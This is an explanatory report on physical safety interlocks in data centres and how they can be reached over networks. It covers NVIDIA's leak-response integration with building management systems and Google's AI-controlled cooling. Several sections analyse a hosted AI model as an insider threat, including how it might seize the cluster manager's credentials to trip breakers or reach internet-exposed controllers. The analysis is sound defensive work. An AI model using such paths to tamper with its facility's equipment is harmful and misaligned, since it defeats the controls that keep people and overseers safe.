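# Physical safety interlocks that depend on networks an AI system can reach

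## What a safety interlock is and how a network can reach it

A safety interlock is a mechanism that blocks or forces a physical action when a stated condition holds. For example, interlocks stop a microwave oven from heating while its door is open and a lift from moving until its doors have closed. Data centres, which house the servers that AI systems run on, have interlocks on doors, breakers, cooling plant and fire suppression. Some of these use only switches and wire. Others work through networked computers in the same building as the machines running the AI. Buildings differ in whether a path leads from those machines to the safety equipment, and in how much anyone could do through it. The usual terms, "connected", "isolated" and "air-gapped", don't describe these differences precisely.

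### From sensor to actuator

A server room might have a locked door, a gas system for putting out fires and a breaker that can cut power to the racks. Smoke detectors on the ceiling are the sensors, which turn a physical condition into an electrical signal. The signal goes to a controller, in this case a fire alarm panel, which checks it against programmed conditions, such as smoke at two detectors rather than one. If they are met, the controller signals the actuators, devices that change something physical on command. The lock releases so that people can leave. The breaker opens and cuts power to the racks, which removes a source of heat. Engineers use the term "trip" for an automatic action like this that puts equipment into its safe state. After a delay for people to get out, a valve opens and gas floods the room, unless someone still inside is pressing a hold button to block the release.

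Any link in that chain can be a plain circuit or a message between computers. A magnetic lock holds a door shut only while current flows through its magnet. If the fire panel has a relay in that circuit, an alarm breaks the circuit and the door opens, whatever the door software is doing at the time. This is a hardwired interlock: switches, relays or mechanical parts that no network message can alter. (The relay is only as good as whatever drives it. A panel that accepts new programming over a network gives away much of the benefit.)

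The alternative is to have one computer signal another. *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), a set of US military building criteria since superseded, used this approach. In a fire, the alarm system signals each door controller, which requires installers to assign addresses and program the alarm and security systems to match. This arrangement is ordinary and it works, but it makes the door's behaviour in a fire depend on two programs, and anyone who can change either one can change what the door does.

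The alarm panel and the door controllers are operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. Information technology (IT) is everything else, including servers, storage, office machines and anything whose output is data. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, lists building automation and physical access control as examples of OT, so a badge reader is in the same category as a power station's controls. Most large buildings connect their OT through a building management system (BMS), which runs equipment such as cooling, power distribution and alarms.

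A safety instrumented system is narrower. It is a separate set of sensors, controllers and actuators used only to shut down a dangerous process. LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026), lecture notes on the NIST guide, give its purpose as emergency shutdown. Chemical plants and refineries use these systems as one of several independent layers of protection. The nearest equivalent in the server room is the fire panel, provided it is separate from the BMS.

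### Three purposes that can conflict

An interlock can protect people, protect equipment, or contain what is inside a room, and these purposes can conflict. The gas system protects the servers, but many of the gases in use can suffocate or otherwise harm anyone who stays in the room, so it needs a delay and a hold button. A longer delay gives people more time to leave but increases the risk to the equipment.

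Doors are the harder case because a designer has to choose in advance what happens when the power fails. A fail-safe lock opens when it loses power or signal, and a fail-secure lock stays shut. The Construction Specifier's *Fail safe vs. fail secure* gives stairwells as the standard use of fail-safe locks. People who have fled into a stairwell may need to get back onto a floor, so a fire alarm cuts power to the locks. Security Sales & Integration's *Electric Locks Should Be Tied Into the Fire System* describes a building whose inspector found fail-secure locks where the code called for fail-safe ones, and no connection between the locks and the fire alarm.

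Doors to rooms that hold secrets are instead meant to stay locked when the power goes out. STIG Viewer's *Vault/Secure Room Storage Standards* (2026) reproduces a US military checklist that requires electric strikes to fail secure, or stay locked, on the doors of rooms with equipment for SIPRNet, the military's classified network. *UFC 4-021-02NF*, an older set of military criteria, explains the risk of magnetic locks, which normally fail safe, or unlock. At an unstaffed site, a power cut can leave the building unsecured until someone arrives.

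Fail-secure locks need not trap anyone, since builders usually pair them with an inside handle that works without power. The handle doesn't help people who need to get in, such as firefighters or repair crews (physical security slowed Facebook's engineers during the company's 2021 outage), and the lock can't contain anything that is able to use the handle.

Cutting the power at an AI facility is the obvious last resort for stopping a system that has gone wrong, but it also unlocks the doors if the building has fail-safe locks without backup batteries. The military checklist asks for backup batteries or generators on the door system and a plan for total loss of power. Asking for both seems right, because batteries only postpone the choice between locked and unlocked doors.

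### Four degrees of reachability

To call a controller "reachable" over a network can mean any of four things, and the difference matters more than the word:

- Read: someone at the far end can see the equipment's state, such as a temperature or whether a door is open.
- Request: they can send a request for an action, and the controller's own logic determines whether anything moves.
- Command: they can operate the actuator directly, or change a setpoint, the target value that a controller tries to hold.
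- Reprogram: they can change the controller's logic, and with it the conditions under which the interlock acts.

Depending on its access, an AI system on a server room's network could watch the smoke detectors, request a power cut that the panel grants only if there is smoke, open the breaker directly, or reprogram the panel so that smoke no longer opens the breaker.

Equipment often permits a different degree of access than its designer intended. Much building equipment uses BACnet or Modbus, communication protocols that date from a time when control networks stood alone, and most installations of them cannot check who sent a message. Claroty's *State of CPS Security*, a 2026 study by a company that sells protection for industrial and building equipment, points out that anyone who can reach such a device can send it commands. Limiting a connection to reading therefore depends on a firewall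 or gateway in the network, because the device itself does not enforce the limit. O'Brien (2026), in *Real-time telemetry requires modern, flexible cybersecurity*, notes that most software links between OT and IT are read-only, but that a read-only permission does not stop someone from compromising the systems at either end. The most reliable way to keep a connection read-only is a one-way gateway, hardware that lets data out of a network and physically cannot carry data back in.

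Corrupted sensor data can also influence a controller, even if no one sends it a command, so an interlock with a perfectly protected controller still depends on its sensors. The National Academies' *Challenges in Federal Facility Control System Cyber Security* (2023), a white paper for the US Federal Facilities Council, warns that altered sensor data could drive a building's control loops to extreme actions. It also describes distinguishing a faulty sensor from a hacked one as an open problem.

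### The path from an AI workload to a controller

An AI system would have to get through several other systems to affect the server room's interlocks over the network. The AI runs as a workload, a program on some of the servers. The cluster manager, the software that administers those servers, starts and stops workloads and can often restart machines or limit their power. From there, the AI would have to reach the facility network, which connects the BMS and other OT, and then the controllers on that network for particular pieces of equipment.

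A connection at one step does not prove a connection at the next. A workload normally has no authority over the cluster manager that runs it. A cluster manager may receive coolant temperatures from the BMS but be unable to send anything back. A BMS may display the fire panel's alarms even though the panel accepts no instructions from it. The whole path allows no more access than its most restrictive step, unless a flaw or a stolen password lifts that restriction. A claim that an AI "could reach the fire suppression" therefore needs evidence that each step connects to the next, and evidence of how much access each connection allows.

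Operators have reasons to build these links. *OT security* (O'Brien, 2025) notes that a building management system (BMS) may connect to cooling, security systems and the management tools used by IT staff, and that connecting to those tools often requires integration with the IT network. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, has published a design that links servers to building controls.

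Cooling gives the clearest commercial motive for letting an AI system control physical equipment. In March 2026 four companies (Phaidra, CoreWeave, Nvidia and Applied Digital) reported a pilot in which AI agents changed the setpoints of cooling units to anticipate heat from the chips. By O'Brien's account, thermal spikes fell by 75% to 80%, and the system responded in under 10 seconds, compared with three to five minutes for the cooling units' own control. He infers that such speed probably needs a continuous two-way connection between the server racks and the cooling controller. The AI here has the "command" degree of access by design. If it goes down, the default cooling controller takes over, but guarding against an agent that keeps sending bad setpoints requires a limit that the agent cannot change.

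### Failing to act, and acting wrongly

A safety interlock reachable over a network can fail to act when needed, leaving a breaker closed while smoke fills the room. It can also trigger without cause, discharging fire-suppression gas into a room with two technicians inside and no fire.

Neither requires an attacker. The white paper from the National Academies describes the 2010 rupture of a Pacific Gas & Electric pipeline in San Bruno, California. Work on a backup power supply led to low voltage, which shut down the monitoring system, and the control logic responded by opening valves. Each part worked roughly as designed, but the valves opened at the wrong moment. Pressure rose, a weak pipe burst, and the explosion destroyed a neighbourhood.

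People notice a wrongful discharge or power cut at once, but an interlock that would fail to act when needed looks the same as one that has had no reason to act. The fault can go unnoticed for years unless someone tests the interlock. In that respect, quiet loss of function is more worrying for a networked interlock than a sudden trip, even though the trip does more visible damage.

### How often building controls are on a network

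Published figures on this are usable, but they come from companies with something to sell, which affects how they present their results. Uptime Institute certifies data centres and sells assessments and research to their operators. Its 2023 survey of owners and operators, reported in *Network complexity heightens cyber-risks for data centers* (2023), is dated but still useful because it distinguished control from connection. *Cyber incidents are common — and often significant* (Donnellan, 2024) compared the 2023 answers with those for 2024. Operators named the systems that someone could control from off site, choosing from a list that included cooling, fire systems, door access, generators and backup power. The share naming each system ranged from 7% to 31% across the two years, with 242 operators answering in 2023 and 287 in 2024.

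Operators connect their systems to networks much more often than they control them from off site. Donnellan writes that most operators put their IT and OT systems on TCP/IP networks, which offices and the internet also use. In 2023, 38% of operators let vendors or other third parties into their data centres' internal networks, and 43% did in 2024. The figure was 38% again in 2025, according to Uptime Institute's *Cybersecurity incidents grow costlier amid persistent complexity* (2025).

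An air gap is the absence of any network connection between two systems. O'Brien calls physical air gaps rare outside high-security settings such as the military, and describes staff routinely crossing supposed gaps with USB drives, software links and remote-access portals. Uptime Institute has also warned that many organisations believe their OT is air-gapped and that people often misuse the term. An operator's statement that its controls are "air-gapped" is therefore weak evidence of isolation until someone has traced the cables.

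In a report published on 29 July 2026, Claroty examined more than 750,000 devices in what it describes as some of the world's biggest data centres. Very little of the building equipment was directly on the internet, but more of it was "one hop" away, meaning it communicated with another system that had a risky connection to the internet.

| Equipment | Devices | Directly on the internet | One hop away |
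|---|---|---|---|
| Power distribution units | 6,486 | 14 | 2,668 (41%) |
| Cooling and ventilation | 3,695 | 1 | 1,204 (33%) |
| Power monitoring | 29,954 | 0 | 5,833 (20%) |
| Building management systems | 39,335 | 266 | 5,410 (14%) |
| All data centre infrastructure | 174,577 | 993 | 32,157 (18%) |

The 993 directly exposed devices are 0.6% of the total, not 0.4% as Claroty states. Elsewhere in the report, Claroty counts 66,395 building management devices rather than 39,335, and the 88% that use insecure protocols are a share of this larger group. Claroty recommends better inventories, network separation and monitoring, and sells products for all three. These issues don't make the main finding implausible, but a device "one hop away" is a neighbour on the network and may be unable to send commands.

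The other study, TrendAI's *An Invisible Attack Surface*, looked from the outside, using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find industrial and building controllers within a kilometre of 1,063 US data centres. It found 6,300 controllers at 3,991 internet addresses. TrendAI is a security vendor too. Its researchers presented the work at the DEF CON hacking conference, and the company sponsored a podcast interview about it, CyberWire's *The Hidden Attack Surface Inside Data Centers* (2026).

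The study's main weakness is that it cannot place any device in a particular building, as TrendAI acknowledges. An internet address maps to wherever the provider registered it, often a city centre, and 92% of the devices fell into 15 such clusters. This weakens the evidence that data centres expose their own controls, although TrendAI argues that it strengthens the core finding, since the devices are real and in the right cities. The best evidence about data centres is a set of 16 devices from Vertiv and Liebert, whose cooling and power equipment is made for them, but even those devices could belong to a server room in an ordinary office.

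The same problem affects TrendAI's most striking comparison. Exposed controllers were found near 13.1% of sites first permitted since 2021 (43 of 327), compared with 4.9% of those from before 2010 (13 of 266). TrendAI suggests that newer sites were built in haste and that the systems that run buildings now come with remote access. Both explanations are plausible, but a site counts as exposed when a provider's registered location is within a kilometre of it, so the trend may reflect where companies build as much as how they build.

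### When the untrusted party is already inside

Both 2026 studies measure the distance from the internet to the building's equipment. This makes sense if the threat comes from outside, as most data centre security assumes. *Data center security* (Ascierto and Traver, 2021) covers the site from the fence inwards to the building, the computer room and the rack, and then covers staff, visitors and remote access. The threats it considers are people who have to get in or abuse a position of trust.

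A hosted AI runs on the facility's own servers with the operator's consent, and if it works as an agent, it may hold passwords and permissions for other systems. The operator may still not fully trust it, because it might make mistakes, follow instructions slipped to it by an outsider, or pursue aims that nobody gave it. A firewall between the internet and the building does not keep an AI already inside from reaching the facility network. That protection depends on the separation between the servers and the facility network, which neither Claroty nor TrendAI measured.

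TrendAI observed that most of the exposed controllers were on ordinary business internet lines, separate from the networks that serve the data centres' computers. An AI on the servers may therefore have no internal path to the controllers. But if the AI can use the internet, and a controller in the same building is open to the internet, then a path exists that leaves the building and comes back in. A diagram of the internal network would not show this path.

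Neither the Uptime Institute survey findings nor the reports by Claroty and TrendAI describe an AI system tampering with the safety equipment of its own facility. People carried out the attacks they do mention. Claroty repeats a threat intelligence company's account that the Russian hacktivist group Killnet attacked a French data centre and a maker of backup power equipment in April 2026, and claimed access to 120,000 power units on 6,000 networks. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports drone strikes on Amazon data centres in the Middle East the month before, and quotes a former White House cyber official who thinks the industry is neglecting cooling, fire suppression and access control.

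In the longest record, Uptime had collected incident reports for 27 years by March 2021 and recorded no outages caused by sabotage, although Ascierto and Traver add that some of the many incidents attributed to human error could have been unauthorised actions. This is reassuring about the past but provides little evidence about hosted AI, because the record ends before AI agents were in wide use. It also counts only outages, so it would not include an interlock that someone had quietly disabled if nobody then needed it.

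## Leak response in NVIDIA's AI data centre design

NVIDIA publishes manuals for connecting the software that runs an AI data centre to the building's breakers and coolant valves. They contain the clearest documented example of a control path from AI servers to physical safety actuators, and they are fairly specific about what each program may do.

Two NVIDIA products connect to a data centre's building management system (BMS). Mission Control, NVIDIA's package for operating its large AI systems, includes a cluster manager, Base Command Manager, that exchanges messages with the BMS. DSX Exchange is a newer, open-source message hub through which many programs, including Base Command Manager, can exchange data with the BMS. With either product, the customer supplies the BMS and a contractor programs it, so parts of NVIDIA's manuals are specifications for equipment that NVIDIA neither makes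 nor controls.

### Why the racks need leak detection

A GB200 NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in running an AI model. In the Mission Control manual, NVIDIA (2025) shows an example rack with a power budget of 135 kilowatts. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which is more than air cooling can comfortably remove from one rack. These racks therefore pump liquid through cold plates, metal blocks pressed against the chips. A coolant distribution unit (CDU) transfers the heat from that liquid to the building's cooling system.

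The drawback of liquid cooling is that it puts coolant close to live electronics. A leak can short-circuit the equipment it reaches, and it can spread for as long as coolant keeps flowing. Responding to a leak may require both cutting the electricity and shutting off the coolant, which are traditionally jobs for different teams. A post on NVIDIA's technical blog (NVIDIA, 2026) gives this as a reason to connect IT and operational technology (OT), because the servers may have to stop their work while the building management system (BMS) deals with power circuits and valves.

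NVIDIA's design has leak sensors at three levels. The first is the tray, a flat drawer in the rack that holds either computing hardware or network switches. Each tray has sensors at its cold plates and at its manifold, the pipework that distributes coolant inside it. A small management controller built into the tray reads these sensors. The rack level has spot sensors and sensing ropes (cables that detect liquid along their length) by the pipes and inside the racks. At the third level, more ropes and spot sensors monitor the CDUs and the data centre's coolant pipes.

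The tray controllers report to the cluster manager, and the BMS reads the rack's rope and spot sensors, so neither system monitors every location. NVIDIA expects the BMS to detect most leaks, but it cannot detect leaks inside a tray, where the coolant is closest to the chips.

### Following a leak through the fault table

NVIDIA's guide to connecting Mission Control with a BMS contains a table of faults and recommended responses. Rearranged to show which system does what, it looks like this:

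| Leak | Detected by | Response decided by | Power | Coolant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a compute tray | Tray controller | Tray controller | Tray shuts down on a timer | No change |
| In a switch tray | Tray controller | Cluster manager | Cluster manager turns the tray off | No change |
| In a rack, found by the cluster manager | Tray controllers | Cluster manager | Cluster manager cuts power inside the rack, then the BMS opens the rack's breakers | BMS closes the supply and return valves |
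| In a rack, found by the BMS | BMS sensors | BMS | BMS opens the rack's breakers | BMS closes the supply and return valves |
| Across a row | BMS sensors | BMS | BMS opens the breakers to every rack in the row | BMS shuts down the row's CDU |

If a fitting drips inside one compute tray, the tray's controller starts its shutdown timer and alerts the cluster manager, which opens a service ticket to have the tray inspected. The cluster manager also notifies the BMS, which takes no action. No breaker or valve moves, and the rest of the rack keeps running.

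If more trays report leaks, the cluster manager treats the problem as a rack leak. By default, it widens its response as the number of leaking devices grows, from the device to the rack, row, room and building. Administrators can edit or delete these rules, or add a grace period before a rule takes effect.

For a rack leak, the cluster manager first cuts the output of the power shelves that supply the rack's trays, which it controls directly without the BMS. It then notifies the BMS, which opens the breakers feeding the rack and closes the valves on both coolant pipes. This step matters most for a safety interlock because OT equipment is operated in response to a program on the IT side that has both identified the fault and chosen the response. By default, the cluster manager requests this physical isolation only for individual racks. The default rules for a row, a room or a building turn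 off servers and racks but don't request any breaker or valve operation.

When a rope in the rack gets wet instead, the BMS itself opens the same breakers and closes the same valves, then informs the cluster manager. It responds to a leak across a row in the same way, but on a larger scale. According to NVIDIA's *BCM MQTT Point Interface Specification* (2025), which lists the items the two systems exchange, the BMS reports a row leak by marking every rack in that row as leaking. NVIDIA's *Architecture*, an overview of DSX Exchange, describes IT-side software that can use the warning to take the affected servers out of service and move their work elsewhere in seconds rather than minutes.

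None of these actuators is unusual. A white paper on cold-plate leaks from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data centre designs, also covers cutting the power, closing solenoid valves and shutting down the CDU. NVIDIA's version stands out because the computers being cooled can start the sequence.

The fault table did not change between versions 2.1 and 2.2 of the guide. Mission Control has since reached 2.3.1, and NVIDIA's *Accelerate Token Production in AI Factories Using Unified Services and Real-Time AI* announced a redesigned version 3.0. The November 2026 blog post, which links to the 2.3.1 guide, still divides the response among tray controllers, the cluster manager and the BMS. It also says the sequence at each site depends on the policies configured there, so the table is best read as NVIDIA's recommendation rather than a record of what any particular building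 does.

### Requests over DSX Exchange

In DSX Exchange, a program posts a message under a label, and a central server, the broker, delivers it to every program that has subscribed to that label. NVIDIA's *Why a Message Bus* rejects the alternative, in which each program keeps checking the BMS for updates, as unworkable for a site drawing a gigawatt of power. For example, server management, workload scheduling, building staff and alarm systems may all need to receive a leak alert at once.

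Most of the traffic is the BMS posting temperatures, flows, power readings and leak alarms. Some programs on the IT side, which NVIDIA calls integrations, also post requests for the BMS to act on. NVIDIA's *BMS Integration Companion Guide*, written for the contractors who program the BMS, says the BMS is "always the authority" on whether to carry out these requests. The BMS may apply a request, ignore it, trim it to an allowed range or fall back on its own default. It sends no reply, so the integration learns the outcome by reading the next state the BMS posts, as any other subscriber would.

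This is the "request" degree of access. The separation between requesting an action and carrying it out is the design's most important safety feature, at least in theory.

Under a second rule, each integration may write only in its own area of the noticeboard. The BMS posts a description of every item, including those that other programs fill in, and the description names the integration responsible. NVIDIA's *BMS Event Bus 1.0.0*, the formal contract, forbids an integration from publishing values for an item assigned to another. A program that tunes the cooling therefore shouldn't be able to send a request in the cluster manager's name to isolate a rack.

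The broker enforces these boundaries. According to NVIDIA's *Authentication*, the broker checks each program's identity when the program connects and attaches a list of the labels the program may read and write. Software agents and building equipment connect by separate routes, with different kinds of credentials. The broker also has an anonymous mode for development, which NVIDIA warns against enabling in production. For one kind of software identity, the broker checks only at connection, so to cut off a misbehaving program, an operator has to disconnect it as well as change its permissions.

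In the Mission Control guide, the broker belongs to the BMS, and the cluster manager connects to it as a client. In the newer DSX Exchange, the broker is part of NVIDIA's software stack, and the BMS is the client. This spares contractors some work and makes the rules more uniform, but it also moves the component that enforces write permissions from the BMS side, which the permissions protect, to the IT side, which they restrict. An intruder with full control of the IT side might then be able to change the permissions, leaving only the BMS's own logic to stop a false request from reaching a breaker.

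### Heartbeats and lost messages

When messages stop arriving through DSX Exchange, it can mean that nothing has changed or that the sender has failed. To distinguish the two, the BMS and each active integration send a heartbeat containing the current time every few seconds. If one side's heartbeat stops, the other can detect that the connection has failed. Either side can also send back the other's timestamp to confirm that messages are getting through in both directions, but NVIDIA makes this optional.

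The contractor is supposed to program the BMS to return to its default or fail-safe control strategy if an integration's heartbeat stops. This is straightforward for cooling, which the BMS can run by itself. For leaks, the BMS still has its own leak-detection ropes and spot sensors but loses the reports from inside the trays.

Individual messages can also be lost while the heartbeat continues. The broker does not guarantee delivery, so senders repeat their current state at intervals, and a receiver that missed one message gets the next. This suits a temperature reading better than a request to isolate a leaking rack, because the repeat may be more than a minute away. NVIDIA's quick-start guide for integrators tells developers to use a direct connection, not the message bus, when a caller needs acknowledgement of one exact request. A request to cut power to wet electronics seems to be such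 a case. However, the BMS posts whether each rack is isolated, so a well-written cluster manager could detect that a rack has not been isolated and repeat the request.

### Cooling requests from an AI agent

An AI agent is one of the integrations that NVIDIA has in mind. It reads data from a CDU, calculates the best temperature for the coolant going to the racks and asks the BMS to aim for it. (Google's data centres, covered in the next section, have a longer record of AI-controlled cooling.)

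The BMS measures the temperature and tries to hold it at a setpoint. The agent can write neither of these values, only a separate requested setpoint. If the request is outside the permitted range, the BMS can substitute the nearest allowed value, which the agent will see in the setpoint that the BMS posts. For a CDU, NVIDIA's *CDU Integration* allows integrations to publish two kinds of item, a temperature request and a "generic" item for anything the standard list doesn't cover.

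Transferring control between an AI agent and the building management system (BMS) requires dedicated signals. The agent may have to signal that it is ready before the BMS starts using its requests. The BMS may also need to report whether AI control is on, whether a human operator has switched it off, or whether the BMS has automatically removed the agent from control because a measured value passed a limit. NVIDIA does not standardise these signals. Each vendor's agent has a separate specification for them, and contractors have to ask for it if nobody supplies one.

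This is better than giving an agent direct control of the setpoint. The BMS limits the range and rate of change, and the agent cannot edit those limits. This addresses the earlier problem of an agent that stays online and keeps sending bad values. An agent could still make poor choices within the limits, but the limits bound the harm if the contractor chose them well.

### How much authority the BMS really keeps

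NVIDIA treats isolation requests differently from temperature requests. It calls isolation requests "actionable" and writes that the BMS is "expected to perform" the isolation. The *NVIDIA Controls and Monitoring Reference Design* covers how to carry it out, but NVIDIA makes that document available only to some of its customers, so outsiders can't check what conditions, if any, it places on opening the breakers.

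The wording also differs between manuals. In the Mission Control manual, the cluster manager sends the BMS "instructions". In the list of exchanged items, the cluster manager "requests" isolation, and in the fault table, the BMS shuts off power and coolant in response to a notification. These terms seem to describe the same exchange, but they imply different amounts of discretion for the BMS. NVIDIA probably wants a fast response to leaks and a BMS that remains in charge of its own equipment. Both goals are reasonable, but they are in tension. If a contractor programs the BMS to carry out every isolation request, the cluster manager has the "command" degree of access, regardless of the manuals' wording.

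NVIDIA "highly" recommends that the building management system (BMS) check incoming setpoints and commands against limits before applying them. The same guide uses stronger language for the naming of data points, where it says "must". Its pre-launch checklist includes an item for implementing guardrails and validation, but the final part, on validating the finished system, covers only message formats, required fields and rack names. It doesn't include a test of whether the BMS rejects a bad request.

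Better enforcement of the limits that NVIDIA suggests also wouldn't help the BMS screen isolation requests. Those limits are minimum and maximum values and rates of change, which suit a temperature, but an isolation request is a yes or a no, so it can't be out of range. Nor can the BMS easily confirm the request by checking for the leak itself, because the cluster manager is useful here for its reports from inside the trays, where the BMS has no sensors. If the BMS acted only after its own leak-detection rope got wet, it would miss the early warnings that the connection is meant to deliver.

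A BMS could also isolate one or two racks at the cluster manager's request and require a person's approval to isolate more, or it could respond more slowly when it receives unusually many requests. Either check would delay the response to a real emergency with many leaks, though ropes and spot sensors should detect an emergency of that size anyway. NVIDIA leaves such additional logic to the requirements of each project.

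### If the cluster manager is wrong

Two protections still work if the cluster manager fails to act, for example because it has crashed, a software fault hides the leak, or an administrator has deleted the relevant rule. The BMS responds to its own sensors, opening breakers and closing valves without help from the IT side. A leaking compute tray shuts down on its own timer.

The fault table lists no shutdown timer for switch trays, so turning one off depends on the cluster manager. Isolating the rack when several trays leak also depends on the cluster manager. Without it, a leak in a switch tray could continue until enough liquid escaped to reach a BMS sensor. NVIDIA's release notes for Mission Control 2.1.0 list a known issue of this type, in which leak detection on GB300 racks could fail in certain configurations and affect the policies for switch leaks. NVIDIA judged that the issue did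 not need to delay the release.

Heartbeats would expose a crash but not a deleted rule or a detection fault, since a program can keep posting the time while failing to detect or respond to leaks. A clerical error can also disrupt the leak response while heartbeats continue. The IT side and the BMS must use identical names for each rack, and NVIDIA warns that leak isolation won't work correctly if the names don't match. If two names were swapped, the leaking rack would stay on while a dry one lost power.

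A cluster manager can also act when there is no leak, and false alarms are the everyday example. A sample log in NVIDIA's *Leak Detection*, a page for administrators, shows four alerts between December 2025 and January 2026, three of them from the same server. Each was graded "large" and cleared within two minutes. They may have been tests or faulty sensors, since leaks that large don't usually stop by themselves so quickly, but a sample in a manual is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. For sensor faults, including false alarms, the fault table recommends an on-site inspection, but someone or something first has to recognise the alarm as false.

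A cluster manager that was malfunctioning, or under an intruder's control, could request isolation for racks with no leak. The rule that each system writes only in its own area wouldn't prevent this, because isolation requests are in the cluster manager's area. Its credentials would be valid and its heartbeat normal, so only the BMS's own logic could refuse the request, and the design leaves that logic to the contractor. Even if the BMS refused, the cluster manager could still shut down the servers by cutting the power shelves itself.

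A false isolation would mostly waste expensive computing time. The rack would end up in its safe state, without power or coolant flow, and nobody would be in danger. The fault table rightly pairs the breakers with the valves, because a running rack can't go without coolant for long. Ideally, a contractor would make the BMS enforce that pairing for every request.

The most reassuring evidence is that NVIDIA's specification limits what the cluster manager can write. Of the 29 items, the BMS alone writes 25. The cluster manager alone writes three, which report a leak in a tray, request that a rack's coolant be shut off and request that its power be cut. Both sides write the heartbeat. No item lets the cluster manager silence a rope, hold a breaker closed or force a valve open. Through this interface, a faulty cluster manager can cause an unnecessary trip, which is the safer failure for a leak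 system, but it can't stop the BMS from responding to a leak that the BMS has detected itself.

That protection is limited because DSX Exchange lets a site and a vendor agree on extra items, so the list at a real facility could be longer. NVIDIA advises keeping many configuration and operator controls off the exchange, which is good advice, but the site decides whether to follow it. The protection also depends on the IT side having no other route into the BMS. A firewall around the broker doesn't help if someone can log in to the controllers for maintenance from the same network.

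Some building owners have stricter rules for the final connection, from the BMS to the machine. The University of Calgary's design standard, *Building Automation System* (2025), requires hardwired start and stop connections to critical equipment such as chillers and boilers, and rules out network messages for that purpose. NVIDIA's public guides leave this connection to the customer. Hardwiring it would keep a stray network message from moving a valve directly, but the BMS, a programmable computer on a network, would still control when the valve moves. A hardwired trip, in which the leak sensor opens the breaker through a relay, would work without either computer for any leak the sensor could detect.

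### Operators' agents and customers' models

The documents show a path that starts at the cluster manager. A customer's AI model runs on the servers as a workload, and nothing in the manuals gives workloads an account on the BMS's broker or permission to post isolation requests. To use the path, a model would first have to gain control of the cluster manager or another program with write access. NVIDIA also sells hardware and software that separates customers on shared systems from one another and from the management layer, which makes that first step harder.

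An air gap wouldn't remove the path, because the cluster manager and the building management system can both be inside the gap and still communicate normally. NVIDIA states in its installation guide that most Mission Control sites are air-gapped, but there the term means that the site has no internet access.

Operators give their own AI agents access on purpose. When NVIDIA launched DSX OS, the software collection that includes DSX Exchange, it promised interfaces that would let AI agents discover "the entire operational surface of the factory" as a catalogue of tools. Its examples are diagnostic, such as linking a GPU fault to a rise in temperature. An agent that discovers a tool may still lack permission to use it, and according to NVIDIA's *Deploying Release Candidates*, the bridge in the software's agent gateway is off by default.

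For a company that develops frontier models and runs its own data centres, its own model is an obvious choice of operations agent. One copy of the model might then run as a workload in the racks while another helps to manage them. No published document describes such a facility connecting its model to leak response. If a facility did, what the model could do would depend mainly on whose credentials it held. It could use a cooling agent's account to request warmer coolant, within limits set by the contractor. The cluster manager's account would let it request the isolation of any rack, and the BMS would be expected to comply.

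## AI control of cooling at Google's data centres

Google's data centres are the best-known case of an AI system operating a building's cooling plant. The AI at first advised human operators, and by 2018 it was changing the settings itself. Google published a list of the safeguards on the system, so outsiders can work out which ones would still work if the AI or the network failed.

### From advice to direct control

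*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) described the first stage. Engineers at Google and DeepMind, its AI laboratory, trained neural networks on temperatures, pump speeds, setpoints and other data recorded by thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a building's total energy use to the energy its computers use. Two others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the software could check its recommendations against operating limits. Operators then vetted the recommendations and carried them out.

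In a live test, the energy used for cooling fell by 40%. The published evidence for this famous figure was thin, mainly a graph of one "typical" day. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers criticised the claim in 2018 because it lacked peer review and nobody could reproduce it.

The operators learned some useful habits from the software, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that they also found carrying out the software's recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The operators asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work, so Google let the AI control the cooling directly. The new system made a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, far more than a person could examine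 carefully.

### One control cycle

In each cycle, the AI, which runs in Google's cloud, collects a snapshot of the cooling system from the sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use and temperature. The AI discards combinations in which it has low confidence, checks the rest against a list of safety constraints written by the operators, and selects the one with the lowest predicted energy use. It sends that choice to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against a separate set of constraints before applying it.

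Google's AI formally has only "request" access, like the AI agents that request setpoints over NVIDIA's DSX Exchange, but it effectively controls the cooling within the local limits.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller account of a controller with a similar core algorithm. DeepMind and Google tested it with Trane, a supplier of building management systems, at a university and at a commercial building with shops and flats. In each cycle, the controller generated about 100,000 candidate actions, each a set of 12 setpoints and on/off switches. It then removed any it predicted would push a measurement, such as a water temperature, past a limit.

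Several networks made each prediction, and the controller treated disagreement among them as uncertainty. A candidate action with an uncertain outcome had to stay further inside the limits. But among the candidates that passed, the controller sometimes favoured an uncertain one because trying it would produce useful training data. This is in tension with the 2018 description of an AI that eliminates low-confidence actions, and it shows how much the safety of such a controller depends on the limits around it.

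### The eight safety mechanisms

Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms but don't say where each one runs, so the middle column below is partly inference. "Neither" means the mechanism should still work if the AI is wrong and the link to the cloud is down.

| Mechanism | Depends on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | The AI | The AI calculates confidence in its own actions |
| Two-layer verification | The AI's software for the first layer, neither for the second | The first check happens in the cloud and the second in the local control system |
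| Constant communication between the AI and the site | The network | Messages have to cross it |
| Continuous monitoring for broken constraints | Probably neither | On-site sensors and software could do this alone |
| Automatic failover to a neutral state | Probably neither | The site could trigger it without the cloud |
| Smooth transfer during failover | Probably neither | The local system can control how fast settings change |
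| Rules and heuristics as backup | Neither | Ordinary automation on site takes over |
| Human override | Neither, for an operator on site | An operator elsewhere would need a network |

Constant communication depends on the network, but this is fairly harmless if it works as a heartbeat, as in DSX Exchange. Uncertainty estimation is the weakest safeguard on the list because a badly trained neural network can assign high confidence to wrong predictions. Luo and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. Their early models often predicted well without using the proposed action at all, because the historical data came from fixed rules that rarely varied the settings. Ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal the fault, so the researchers had to build tests that changed one setting at a time.

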